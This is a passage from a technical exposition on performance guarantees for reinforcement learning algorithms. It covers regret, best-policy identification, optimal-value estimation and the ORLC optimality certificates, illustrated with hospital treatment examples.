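for small $\delta$, where option 1 is the best and $\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu_1)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how quickly results from option $i$ show that its success rate isn't $\mu_1$. For the 80% and 70% treatments, the sum is $0.10/0.0282 \approx 3.6$. The exact form of the bound at 95% confidence gives at least 9.4 lost successes on average. An equal split, with the best possible stopping rule, loses about $7.5\ln(1/\delta)$ successes for small $\delta$, roughly twice the minimum. When one treatment nearly always works and the other nearly never does, the ratio can become arbitrarily large.

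A proof that incurs less regret takes longer. To minimize regret, the hospital gives the worse treatment to as few patients as the bound allows. That is just enough patients to distinguish the worse treatment from one whose success rate is known exactly, so the hospital has to give the better treatment to many more patients to measure its success rate very precisely. Yang and colleagues prove that any algorithm with asymptotically minimal regret needs a total number of rounds that grows faster than $\ln(1/\delta)$. The extra rounds add no regret because the algorithm chooses the best option in them.

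The Double KL-UCB algorithm keeps two candidates: a leader, chosen by an optimistic score, and a challenger, chosen by a more generous one. In each round it flips a biased coin to decide which to play, and it usually plays the leader. The occasional challenger rounds are essential, because running the standard optimistic algorithm until it has proof would take on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds, while Double KL-UCB takes fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)\,(\ln\ln(1/\delta))^2$ as $\delta$ shrinks.

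In simulations with two and with five options, Double KL-UCB often had lower regret than two established identification algorithms. But it is optimal only in the limit of small $\delta$. The formula for the coin gives the challenger a probability of $1/\ln\ln(1/\delta)$, capped at one half, and the cap applies until $\delta$ falls below about 0.0006. At 95% or even 99.9% confidence, the original algorithm's coin is therefore fair, and the hospital would choose at random between the two candidates. If there were only two treatments, it would again split patients equally between them.

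### Identifying the best policy

In tasks with several steps, the counterpart is best-policy identification, which aims for a PAC guarantee on a single good policy. The lecture slides *MVA 2026* (Kaufmann, 2026) define it for a learner that decides when to stop. Because the stopping time depends on the data, the learner can stop early on an easy task. A bound for the hardest task of a given size can't reflect this, so researchers look for instance-dependent bounds, which vary with the task.

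Learning is harder here than in a bandit because the learner can only reach the state it wants to study through its own actions. The algorithm Navigate and Stop, from *Navigating to the Best Policy in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), estimates the task, calculates how often it should visit each state and action to rule out other possible best policies, and chooses actions to approach those frequencies. It stops when the evidence is strong enough. The paper gave the first instance-dependent bound for a learner that must move through the task this way, but the guarantee was asymptotic.

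An asymptotic guarantee can leave out most of the steps a learner needs at ordinary confidence levels. The theory gives the number of steps as $\ln(1/\delta)$ times a task-dependent constant, the characteristic time, and leaves out anything that doesn't grow with $\ln(1/\delta)$. Suppose the characteristic time is 1,000 steps and the omitted part is 100,000. At 95% confidence, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3, so the learner needs about 103,000 steps and the theory accounts for 3,000 of them.

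*Non-Asymptotic Best Policy Identification Guarantees in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the first bound for Navigate and Stop that holds at a finite confidence level, for tasks with deterministic rewards. The bound contains the characteristic time and several other quantities, including the connectivity of the task, which reflects how easily the learner can move between states, and the curvature of the optimal characteristic time, which measures its sensitivity to changes. These quantities all depend on the true task, which the learner doesn't know, so the hospital can use the bound to understand why some tasks need more data, but not to calculate the number of patients in advance. The algorithm has to decide when to stop from the data it collects.

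*Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes* (2026) presents a computationally efficient method that is also asymptotically optimal, but its guarantees don't show how the amount of data needed depends on the number of states, actions or steps. The paper describes tight guarantees at moderate confidence as an open challenge. Users usually want a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best rather than the exactly optimal one, and the method's extension to that case has suboptimal guarantees.

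Researchers also can't simply translate results about regret into results about identification. The worst-case bounds for the two are easily related, but the instance-dependent bounds are not, and *Optimistic PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves a hardness result that explains why. The difficulty is more basic in tasks that never restart, where the learner is judged by its long-run average reward. A policy can earn more than the best one for a very long time, and the learner doesn't know how long it must wait before the order reverses. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no online algorithm can identify a near-optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and a measure of how much the starting state matters.

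### Knowing the best value before the best policy

Identification produces both a good policy and a bound on its gap. The gap alone requires only the optimal value, a single number, while a policy may have thousands of parameters. So it might be possible to learn the optimal value before finding the policy that achieves it.

Kong, Valiant and Brunskill (2019) note in *Sublinear Optimal Policy Value Estimation in Contextual Bandits* that in a simple bandit, such as a choice among a few unrelated treatments, estimating the best option's value takes about as many samples as finding a nearly best option. In contextual bandits, where each episode is one choice made after seeing the context, estimating the best policy's value can take fewer samples than finding a nearly best policy.

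Their model describes each patient by a vector $x$ of $d$ features. Treatment $a$ has an expected reward of $\beta_a^{\top}x + b_a$, with a separate weight vector $\beta_a$ and constant $b_a$ for each treatment. In the basic version, the features follow a Gaussian distribution with a known covariance, which we can rescale so that the features are independent with variance 1. The optimal value is then

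$$V^{\star} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\big(\beta_a^{\top}x + b_a\big)\Big].$$

Fitting a weight vector takes at least $d$ patients, because it has $d$ unknown entries. But the optimal value depends only on how the expected rewards of the $K$ treatments are jointly distributed across patients, and this distribution is Gaussian with means $b_a$ and covariances $\beta_a^{\top}\beta_{a'}$. For two treatments, the optimal value therefore depends on five numbers (two means, two variances and one covariance), however many features there are.

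Suppose two treatments both average 60 points on a recovery score. The predicted difference between them varies across patients, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Choosing the better treatment for each patient gains an average of $25/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 10$ points, so the best policy averages about 70. The hospital can know that average without knowing which patients should receive which treatment.

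The estimator works with pairs of patients. For a treatment whose constant is zero, let patients $i$ and $j$ have features $x_i$ and $x_j$ and rewards $y_i$ and $y_j$. The product $y_i y_j x_i^{\top}x_j$ has expected value $\beta^{\top}\beta$. Each of the vectors $y_i x_i$ and $y_j x_j$ is an extremely noisy estimate of the weights, but the noise in the two is independent, so it cancels on average in the product. The hospital can form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs from $n$ patients, and the variance of the averaged estimate is of order $(d+n)/n^2$, which is small once $n$ is well above $\sqrt d$. The same method, with one patient from each of two treatments, gives the covariances between treatments. The algorithm then draws samples from the resulting Gaussian distribution and averages the highest value in each sample.

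The number of patients per treatment is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt d\,\log K\,\log(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. With 10,000 features, $\sqrt d$ is 100. The result covers only fairly coarse errors, with $\varepsilon$ at least $\sqrt{\log K}/d^{1/4}$, which is about 0.08 for two treatments and 10,000 features. At this limit, $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ is of order $d$ again and the saving has gone. This makes the method most useful as an early check on whether the best available policy is worth pursuing. Kong and colleagues had such a check in mind for designers who must decide whether their features and treatments are good enough, and they tried it on data about joke recommendations and cancer drug doses.

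They also prove that no method can do much better in this setting, even if it chooses each treatment adaptively. If the covariance of the features is unknown, the required sample size is still below $d$ but much closer to it. A hospital with many old records can avoid most of the extra samples by estimating the covariance from those records, because it depends only on patients' features, not on how the treatments would have worked.

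### Why contexts in general are harder

The shortcut relies on the Gaussian assumption, under which means and covariances determine the distribution of predicted rewards. Lee, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove lower bounds showing that the general problem is hard. They still achieve a sample size of order $\sqrt d$ under stronger assumptions.

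To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose patients fall into 10,000 equally common types, with one feature for each type, and the hospital knows that treatment 1 succeeds with 50% of patients of every type. In a mild world, treatment 2 succeeds with 70% of patients in half the types and 30% in the other half. In an extreme world, it succeeds with 90% in one eighth of the types, 10% in another eighth and 50% in the rest. In both worlds, treatment 2's success rate averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 20 points across types, but the best policy succeeds with 60% of patients in the mild world and 55% in the extreme one.

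Suppose the hospital gives treatment 2 to 5,000 patients. It can expect about 1,250 pairs of patients of the same type, which is enough to estimate the standard deviation as 20 points, give or take about two. But the outcomes for one, two or three patients of the same type have the same probabilities in both worlds, so telling the worlds apart takes groups of at least four. The hospital can expect only about 26 groups of four, which is far too few. If it assumed a Gaussian distribution, it would estimate the best success rate as 58%, which is wrong in both worlds.

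It can still bound the best success rate from above. When two treatments have the same average success rate, choosing the better one for each patient raises that rate by at most half the standard deviation of the difference between them, whatever the distribution. So the best policy succeeds with at most 60% of patients in either world, apart from error in the estimated standard deviation. If the hospital's program already succeeds with 58%, its gap is at most about 0.02, and nobody needs to find out which of the 10,000 types respond to treatment 2. If the program succeeds with 45%, the gap is at most about 0.15 but may be smaller.

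Lee and colleagues give an upper bound of this kind for many treatments and general distributions of contexts. They can estimate it from on the order of $\sqrt d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and it is tight up to a constant factor when the contexts are Gaussian. They use it to choose between models and to test whether treatments have different effects. The bound still relies on the linear model, so if the best treatment depends on an interaction between features that the model leaves out, the value of the best policy may exceed the bound.

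### Upper bounds from a simulator

Belomestny and colleagues bound the optimal value in tasks with many steps. Their upper value iteration procedure, UVIP, takes any policy $\pi$ and computes a function $V^{\mathrm{up}}$ that is at least as high as the optimal value in every state, so the difference $V^{\mathrm{up}}(x) - V^{\pi}(x)$ is an upper bound on the policy's gap from state $x$.

The method starts from the idea of an upper solution, which is a function that satisfies

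$$V^{\mathrm{up}}(x) \ge \max_a\Big\{r(x,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^{\mathrm{up}}(Y_a)\big]\Big\}$$

in every state $x$. Here $r(x,a)$ is the reward for action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $Y_a$ is the random next state. The right-hand side is one round of value iteration. Since a round never raises an upper solution, and repeated rounds converge to the optimal value, every upper solution lies at or above the optimal value.

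A simulator supplies random next states but not the expectation inside the maximum. One could draw a next state for every action, take the best result and average over many draws. This gives an upper solution, because the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. But this solution may be far too high, because it assumes the learner can choose an action after seeing how each would turn out.

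UVIP removes much of that hindsight with a martingale correction, a random term whose expected value is zero. For each action, it measures how lucky the draw was by the value that policy $\pi$ would have from the new state, compared with the average of that value over possible next states. It subtracts the luck before taking the maximum:

$$V^{\mathrm{up}}(x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\Big\{r(x,a) + \gamma\Big(V^{\mathrm{up}}(Y_a) - \big(V^{\pi}(Y_a) - \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(Y_a)]\big)\Big)\Big\}\Big].$$

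As in value iteration, the algorithm starts from an initial guess and applies this equation repeatedly until the values settle.

A two-stage treatment shows the effect and is short enough to need no discounting. Drug A stabilizes 80% of patients and drug B 60%, and nobody recovers without first becoming stable. A good follow-up treatment then cures every stable patient, and a poor one cures half. The best policy uses drug A and the good follow-up, which cures 80% of patients. The hospital's program uses drug B and the poor follow-up, which cures 30%, so its optimality gap is 0.50.

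The program assigns a value of 0.5 to a stable patient and 0 to an unstable one. After drug A, the program's average value is 0.4, so the correction subtracts 0.1 from a successful draw and adds 0.4 to a failed one. After drug B, the average is 0.3, so the correction subtracts 0.2 from a successful draw and adds 0.3 to a failed one.

| Simulated outcome | Probability | Best result without correction | Best result with correction |
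|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A stabilizes the patient | 0.80 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Only drug B does | 0.12 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Neither does | 0.08 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average | | 0.92 | 0.848 |

The correction lowers the bound on the optimal value from 0.92 to 0.848, and the reported gap from 0.62 to 0.548. If the program's values in the next states had equalled the optimal ones, the correction would have removed all the effect of luck and lowered the bound to exactly 0.80. UVIP is therefore most accurate for good policies, and it reports a gap of zero for an optimal policy.

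The bound can be loose for poor policies. The guarantee only limits the largest reported gap to $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest true gap. With a discount factor of 0.9, this factor is 19, so the guarantee allows a reported gap of up to 0.38 for a policy whose true gap never exceeds 0.02. Because gaps are never negative, we can lower the factor to 10. If $D$ is the largest true gap, the correction leaves at most $D$ of luck in each step. Over all future steps, this adds at most $\gamma D/(1-\gamma) = 9D$ to the optimal value, so the reported gap is at most $10D$. Even with this tighter limit, a large reported gap doesn't prove that the policy is poor.

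An inaccurate estimate of $V^{\pi}$ in the correction loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it, as long as the correction still averages zero. But if the hospital overestimates its program's value in the final subtraction, the reported gap may be too small. Averages from a finite number of draws also have sampling error, so the user must allow a margin for it.

UVIP needs a simulator that can try any action from any state, because the maximum in the equation compares the next states that result from taking each action in the same state. In a real episode, the agent takes only one action at each step. A hospital's simulator is least reliable for treatments the hospital has rarely used.

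### Estimates from a learned model

A learner without a simulator can build a model from its own records and estimate policy values as if the model were correct. These plug-in estimates suit runtime verification, which checks a system while it operates. *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho, 2023) proposes monitors that check whether learning meets expectations of quality and speed. A natural measure of quality is the optimality ratio $\hat V^{\pi}/\hat V^{\star}$, which the monitor calculates from the learned model. A ratio of 1 means that no policy has a higher value in that model.

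Computing the ratio requires no extra episodes, and the result becomes accurate once the learner has tried every relevant action often enough. Before that, it leaves out rewards that the learner has never found. For example, a learner might have tried two treatments, with success rates of 60% and 70%, but never a third that succeeds 80% of the time. If its model omits the third treatment or gives it a value of zero, the estimated ratio for a policy that uses the 70% treatment is 1, while the true ratio is 0.70/0.80, or about 0.88.

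For some learners the ratio carries no information. A program that always follows the best policy in its current model has $\hat V^{\pi} = \hat V^{\star}$ by construction, so its ratio is 1 in every episode, even when the model is badly wrong. The monitor repeats the program's error because both use that model.

Noise can have the opposite effect and make a policy look worse than it is. In the earlier example of 20 equally good policies, the highest observed rate averaged about 82% although every true rate was 70%. A monitor that compares this 82% with a well-measured 70% gives an optimal policy a ratio of about 0.85 instead of 1. Since the plug-in ratio can be too high because of unexplored rewards or too low because of noise, a user can't treat it as a bound in either direction.

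A learner can deal with unexplored rewards by assuming that they are as high as possible. If the model gives the untried treatment a success rate of 100%, the ratio for the 70% policy falls to 0.70. That is below the true 0.88, but the hospital can't mistake it for a sign that it has finished learning. If the learner also adds a margin for noise to every other estimate, it can calculate an upper limit on the optimal value from ordinary episodes. ORLC, the certificate algorithm of Dann and colleagues, builds on limits of this kind.

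## Bounds on the gap issued before each episode

A bound on the gap combines an upper limit on the optimal value with a lower limit on the value of the policy that the learner is about to use. If both limits hold, the gap can't exceed the difference between them, which the learner can compute from past data before the episode starts. Dann and colleagues built their framework on this difference. Before each episode, an algorithm has to announce its policy and two certificates. The return certificate is an interval that should contain the policy's value, and the optimality certificate is an upper bound on the policy's gap.

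Before the next patient arrives, the hospital might then read that the program's policy succeeds for between 52% and 80% of patients and that its success rate is at most 27 percentage points below the best possible.

### The two conditions

The framework is called IPOC, for individual policy certificates. Write $I_k$ for the interval and $c_k$ for the bound on the gap in episode $k$. An algorithm has an IPOC bound $F$ if it meets two conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first is that every certificate is correct:

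$$V^{\pi_k} \in I_k \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_k \le c_k \quad\text{for every episode } k.$$

The second limits the size of the certificates, in one of two versions. The cumulative version limits their sum, and the mistake version limits how many of them exceed a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} c_k \le F(T,\delta)\ \text{ for every } T, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \#\{k : c_k > \varepsilon\} \le F(\varepsilon,\delta)\ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0.$$

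$F$ may also depend on the task, for example on its number of states.

An algorithm could meet the first condition without learning anything, by always outputting the interval from 0 to $H$ and a maximum gap of $H$. The second condition rules this out only if its bound is tight enough. Such certificates add up to $HT$ after $T$ episodes, so they violate any cumulative bound that grows more slowly than $T$. They also exceed every tolerance below $H$ in every episode, so they violate any finite mistake bound. A cumulative bound of $F = HT$ would still permit them, so users learn little from an IPOC bound until they know how fast $F$ grows.

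No gap exceeds its certificate, so any limit on the certificates also limits the gaps. The mistake version therefore implies uniform-PAC, and the cumulative version implies a regret bound. Unlike those guarantees, certificates also let the hospital identify which patients may have a large gap and treat them differently.

An older framework, KWIK ("knows what it knows"), also requires an algorithm to declare how well it will do. As Dann and colleagues describe it, the algorithm only has to say whether its output will beat a threshold fixed in advance, so the user gets a yes or no instead of a number.

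### A choice between two treatments

Suppose the hospital has given treatment A to 400 patients, of whom 70% recovered, and treatment B to 100 patients, of whom 66% recovered. Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% margins of 0.068 for A and 0.136 for B, so A's success rate lies between 0.632 and 0.768, and B's between 0.524 and 0.796.

An optimistic algorithm picks B because its upper limit, 0.796, is higher. If the intervals hold, neither treatment can do better than 0.796, so this is also an upper limit on the optimal value. The certificate for B is then 0.796 − 0.524 = 0.27. If the algorithm had picked A, the certificate would have been 0.796 − 0.632 = 0.16.

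Optimism selects B, the treatment with the worse certificate, because the hospital has less data on it. If the observed rates are the true ones, B's gap is only 0.04, and most of the 0.27 bound comes from the lack of data.

These intervals are too narrow for a real certificate. Each holds with 95% probability, so the probability that both hold is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. A bigger problem is that the program recomputes them after every patient, and an interval designed for a single look at the data will eventually miss the true rate if it is recomputed indefinitely. ORLC, the main algorithm of Dann and colleagues, uses wider margins that hold for all treatments and all episodes at once. The table applies them to the same data, with $\delta = 0.05$.

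| Intervals | Certificate for B | Certificate for A |
|---|---|---|
| Each holds with 95% probability | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Both hold together with 95% probability | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ORLC, tighter version | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| ORLC, simple version | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row comes from a simpler version with cruder margins. It has the same theoretical guarantee as the tighter version, but after 500 patients its certificates are still no better than the ceiling on rewards.

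### How ORLC computes a certificate

ORLC stands for optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates. It handles tasks with a finite table of states and actions, a fixed starting state, and transition probabilities that stay the same throughout the episode. Before episode $k$ it does the following:

1. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it counts how often it has taken $a$ in $s$, which gives $n(s,a)$. It also computes the average reward $\hat r(s,a)$ and the fraction of visits $\hat P(s'|s,a)$ that led to each next state $s'$. These numbers make up the empirical model.
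2. Starting from the last step and working back to the first, it computes an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each action:

$$Q^{\mathrm{up}}_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\mathrm{up}}_{h+1}(s') + \psi_h(s,a),$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{low}}_h(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\mathrm{low}}_{h+1}(s') - \psi_h(s,a).$$

3. It raises any result below 0 to 0, and lowers any result above $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can yield, to that number.
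4. In each state it chooses the action with the highest $Q^{\mathrm{up}}$, and takes both values of that action as $V^{\mathrm{up}}$ and $V^{\mathrm{low}}$ for the state.
5. When it reaches the starting state $s_1$, it announces the policy, the interval from $V^{\mathrm{low}}_1(s_1)$ to $V^{\mathrm{up}}_1(s_1)$, and the width of that interval as the optimality certificate. Then it plays the episode.

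$V^{\mathrm{up}}$ is an upper bound on the value of the best policy because the algorithm computes it by taking the maximum over all actions. The algorithm computes $V^{\mathrm{low}}$ using the actions it has chosen, so this is a lower bound on the value of its own policy.

A two-stage treatment shows how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose a first drug has stabilized 80% of 400 patients, and the hospital then chooses between A and B as the follow-up for stable patients, with the same records for A and B as before. Nobody recovers without becoming stable. With simple 95% intervals, the optimistic value is 0.868 × 0.796 = 0.69 and the pessimistic value is 0.732 × 0.524 = 0.38, so the certificate is 0.31. About 0.22 of this comes from the follow-up, whose certificate of 0.27 is multiplied by the 80% chance of reaching that stage. The remaining 0.09 comes from uncertainty about the first drug.

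In general, a certificate depends on how uncertain the learner is about the states and actions its policy is likely to visit. An action the learner has hardly tried doesn't enlarge the certificate if the policy avoids it. The policy avoids it only when even the action's optimistic value is lower than that of another action.

### The bonus

The bonus $\psi$ has to cover every error in the empirical model. In the simple version it is

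$$\psi_h(s,a) = \big(1+\sqrt{12}\,\sigma\big)\,\phi(n) + 45SH^2\phi(n)^2 + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\big(V^{\mathrm{up}}_{h+1}(s') - V^{\mathrm{low}}_{h+1}(s')\big),$$

where $n$ is $n(s,a)$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $V^{\mathrm{up}}_{h+1}$ over the possible next states in the empirical model, and

$$\phi(n) = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{0.52}{n}\left(1.4\,\ln\ln\max(n,e) + \ln\frac{26SA(H+1+S)}{\delta}\right)}\right\}.$$

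The function $\phi$ serves as a Hoeffding margin. Its $\ln\ln n$ term, which grows extremely slowly, corrects for checking the data after every episode. Since $\phi$ doesn't contain the episode number, the margin for an unused action stays the same, whereas the standard upper-confidence-bound score keeps rising.

The last term of the bonus uses the certificate's upper and lower limits to speed up learning. A tight margin for the optimal value depends on how much that value varies across the next states. The learner doesn't know the optimal value, so it uses the variation in $V^{\mathrm{up}}$ and adds an allowance for how far $V^{\mathrm{up}}$ lies above the optimal value. Earlier algorithms could not observe that distance, and their analyses bounded it through a long indirect argument that loosened the guarantees. ORLC also computes a lower limit, $V^{\mathrm{low}}$, so $V^{\mathrm{up}} -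 V^{\mathrm{low}}$ is an observable bound on the distance.

The lower limit is difficult to establish because the policy is judged with the same data that produced it. A common solution is to bound the error in all the transition probabilities together. This covers every policy the learner might have built, but it widens the interval by a factor of about $\sqrt S$. Dann and colleagues instead apply the statistical bound to the optimal value function, which is unknown but doesn't depend on the data. They account separately for the difference between the optimal value and the current policy's value, again using $V^{\mathrm{up}} - V^{\mathrm{low}}$. That difference shrinks because the algorithm learns efficiently, so the factor of $\sqrt S$ disappears from the main term.

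### How fast the certificates shrink

The main theorem about ORLC is a mistake IPOC bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes with a certificate above $\varepsilon$ is at most of order

$$\left(\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\delta},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For small tolerances the first term dominates, and it matches the known lower bound. Halving the tolerance then quadruples the number of episodes. The power of $H$ is lower than in the $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ bound for PAC learning because ORLC assumes that the transition probabilities don't change from one step to the next, which lets it pool data across steps.

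The second term is larger than the first until $\varepsilon$ falls to about $1/(SH)$. With 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and a tolerance of 0.5, the first term is 40,000 and the second is a million. Both reach 25 million at a tolerance of 0.02. So at the tolerances most users would care about, the bound is far from the best possible rate.

Dann and colleagues compared the tighter version of ORLC with UBEV and another leading algorithm on random tasks with 20 states and four actions. ORLC reached the best policy much sooner than either, and its lead was larger in 50-step episodes than in ten-step ones. The curves show single runs, though the team reports consistent results on other runs and tasks.

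### When patients differ

A table of states can't represent thousands of different patient histories, so Dann and colleagues also built ORLC-SI (SI for "side information"). It receives a list of features, called the context, before each episode and assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of these features. It estimates the weights of these functions by least squares for each state and action. The rest of the procedure is the same, with an optimistic and a pessimistic backward pass for the current patient.

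The margins now depend on how much data there is on similar contexts. If the features record only which of several types a patient belongs to, the margin for a patient is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of earlier patients of the same type who received the same treatment. The margin is therefore about ten times as wide with 100 such patients as with 10,000. When features overlap, data on one type of patient also narrow the margins for similar types.

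ORLC-SI has only a cumulative IPOC bound. The sum of its certificates grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, so the average certificate shrinks towards zero, but large ones can keep appearing. Dann and colleagues prove that they can with an example in which two kinds of patient arrive in turn and each of two treatments is better for one kind. The margin contains a logarithmic term that grows with all the data on a treatment, from both kinds of patient. When the program stops giving treatment 2 to the first kind, who do better on treatment 1, it still gives treatment 2 to the second kind. The margin for the first kind therefore slowly widens until the program tries treatment 2 on them again. This happens infinitely often, at ever longer intervals.

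### The simulations

The best-known test of certificates used ORLC-SI rather than ORLC. The task had 10 states, 40 actions and five steps, with rewards that depended on a context of ten features. In the first half of the four million episodes, four features were almost always near zero. In the second half, all ten followed the same distribution, so contexts that had been rare became common. Dann and colleagues compare this to a call centre during a regional outage, when many customers suddenly ring about the same unfamiliar problem.

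The certificates jumped along with the true gaps, and the correlation between the two over the run was 0.94. Correlation doesn't measure how close they were in size, since a certificate that was always ten times the gap would have a correlation of 1 with it. Both also decline as the learner gains experience, which raises the correlation even if the certificate doesn't separate good policies from bad ones at a given stage.

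A second experiment gives a better idea of what a user would face. It ran for eight million episodes, each a single choice among 40 actions, again with ten features. The correlation was 0.88. If an operator gave customers a discount whenever the certificate exceeded 0.2, the policy really would be more than 0.2 below the best in slightly more than 42% of the discounted episodes. The rest of the discounts would be unnecessary. The operator would miss no policy with a gap above 0.2, as long as the certificates were valid.

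The certificates can flag drops in performance that a check for unfamiliar contexts would miss. Dann and colleagues showed this in a third experiment, in which ORLC chose among 100 options with no context. Its performance still dropped occasionally because it returned to poor options that it had not yet ruled out, and the certificates rose in those episodes.

In all these simulations, the researchers generated tasks that satisfied the algorithms' assumptions exactly. The results therefore show how informative certificates are when those assumptions hold.

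### What a valid certificate leaves open

A certificate concerns the expected reward, not the outcome for an individual patient. If the best possible policy succeeds with 80% of patients, a program with a gap of zero still fails with 20% of patients. Dann and colleagues suggest that future certificates could cover other properties, such as the average result in the worst few per cent of episodes, which matters more in medicine than the overall average.

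As with a PAC guarantee, the failure probability applies to whole runs. With $\delta = 0.1$, one run in ten may contain many false certificates, and the hospital can't tell from the certificates whether its run is one of them.

ORLC-SI's guarantee also holds only if the relation between features and results stays fixed. If an infection becomes resistant to a drug, the old data on that drug still narrow the margins, and the program may issue a small certificate for a treatment that no longer works. A changing mix of patients doesn't make the certificates false, because the guarantee allows contexts to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an opponent.

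Steier warns against applying guarantees for linear models to features taken from an arbitrary neural network, because the linear assumption then usually fails and the bound creates false confidence. He recommends first collecting data with random actions, fitting linear value functions, and checking them on held-out data. In each state, the predicted value should equal, on average, the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. If the errors grow with the length of the episode, the linear model is wrong.

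A certificate can also be correct but too loose to be useful for millions of episodes. In a problem with 10 states, 40 actions, five steps per episode and $\delta = 0.1$, the middle term of ORLC's simple bonus, $45SH^2\phi(n)^2$, is about 100 after 1,000 visits to a state-action pair and 10 after 10,000 visits. It falls below 1 only after about 104,000 visits. As long as every pair has a bonus above 1, all the pessimistic values are 0 and all the optimistic ones are at their maximum, so the certificate is exactly 5, the largest possible gap. If the learner spread its visits evenly over the 400 pairs, this would last for about eight million episodes.

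The tighter version uses the smallest of several valid bonuses. In the same task, all of its bonuses are below 1 after at most about 6,200 visits per pair, or half a million episodes if visits are spread evenly. A hospital that treats 10,000 patients a year would need 50 years to reach that many episodes. Even then, the certificate may be a large fraction of 5.

### Acting on a large certificate

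A large certificate can mean that the policy is bad or that the learner lacks the data to show that it is good. In the second simulation, the two cases were about equally common. The user has to decide what to do without knowing which case applies.

Dann and colleagues suggest that an expert could take over for a single episode and choose the treatment. Steier proposes deploying the policy only when its certificate is below the tolerance, and collecting more data if it stays above. This works well if the data can come from somewhere harmless, such as a test group or a simulator that closely matches the real task. But if the data can only come from the patients themselves, the rule can prevent the learning that would lower the certificate.

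Suppose the hospital overrides its program whenever the certificate exceeds 0.20. With the simple intervals above, the program proposes B with a certificate of 0.27, so the doctors use A instead, which has a certificate of 0.16. The same happens with every later patient. Since no one receives B, its upper limit stays at 0.796, and the hospital never learns whether B is the better treatment. If A keeps succeeding with 70% of patients, its certificate can't fall below about 0.10, so no treatment would ever qualify under a threshold of 0.05.

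The alternative is to accept the large certificate for a limited number of patients. If the next 60 receive B and 66% of them recover, B's upper limit drops just below A's, and the program switches to A with a certificate of 0.14. If the observed rates are the true ones, the trial loses between two and three recoveries on average. Before the trial starts, the certificate already guarantees that the gap is at most 0.27, so treating 60 patients with B loses at most about 16 expected recoveries compared with the best possible treatment. The hospital can use that number to decide whether the trial is acceptable.

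When doctors take over, the program can still learn from the result, because its counts don't depend on who chose the action. This holds only if the doctors base their decisions on information the program has. If they give A to patients who look frail, and nobody records the frailty, A's success rate will seem too low, and the intervals may be wrong for both treatments.

If the episodes have no context, a policy's value is the same in every episode, so a certificate that was valid once remains valid for that policy. The hospital can therefore return to the policy with the smallest certificate so far whenever the latest policy looks too risky. With contexts, a small certificate for yesterday's patient doesn't carry over to today's.

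Users who mainly want to avoid doing worse than they do now should look at the lower end of the return certificate instead of the optimality certificate. B's interval starts at 0.52, so the hospital can't rule out that B is much worse than a current practice that succeeds 70% of the time.

### Deciding when to stop and what to explore

More recently, *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to decide when to stop learning, in tasks where the aim is a high long-run average reward. Its algorithm works through increasingly large datasets. On each one, for a range of discount factors, it computes a lower limit on the average reward of the policy it has found and an upper limit on the best average reward. It stops as soon as one pair of limits is close enough together to prove that the policy is within the user's tolerance.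 The upper limit is harder to establish because it has to cover all policies, including those the algorithm has never considered. The user doesn't have to know in advance how much the starting state matters, although this affects how much data the task requires.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, use certificates to decide what to explore next. Their learner is given $M$ reward functions for the same environment, such as safety, efficiency and user preference, and must find a good policy for each. In every phase it computes an optimistic and a conservative estimate for each reward, then runs more episodes on the rewards where the two differ most. It multiplies the probability of working on a reward by $e^{g/H}$, where $g$ is the difference between the estimates, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if two rewards start at 50% each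 in a ten-step task ($H = 10$) and their differences are 5 and 1, their probabilities become about 60% and 40%.

The conservative estimate comes from fresh episodes, which avoids the bias of judging a policy with its own training data. After each phase of $K$ learning episodes, the learner replays that phase's policies for another $8K$ episodes and uses these only for evaluation. The estimate multiplies the value expected after an action by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of replay samples for that action, rather than subtracting a bonus. If the phase's learning episodes included the action too rarely, it multiplies by zero. Otherwise, the estimate keeps half of the future value with one sample and 99% of it with 99 samples.

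With this design, the number of episodes needed grows as $SAH^3\log M/\varepsilon^2$, up to other logarithmic factors, so learning for 1,000 rewards takes much less than 1,000 times the data for one. But eight of every nine episodes go to evaluation. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a hospital would have to treat most patients with earlier policies to collect measurements. The estimates are also averages over all the policies in a phase, so they don't give a separate guarantee for each patient.

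### Certificates for neural networks

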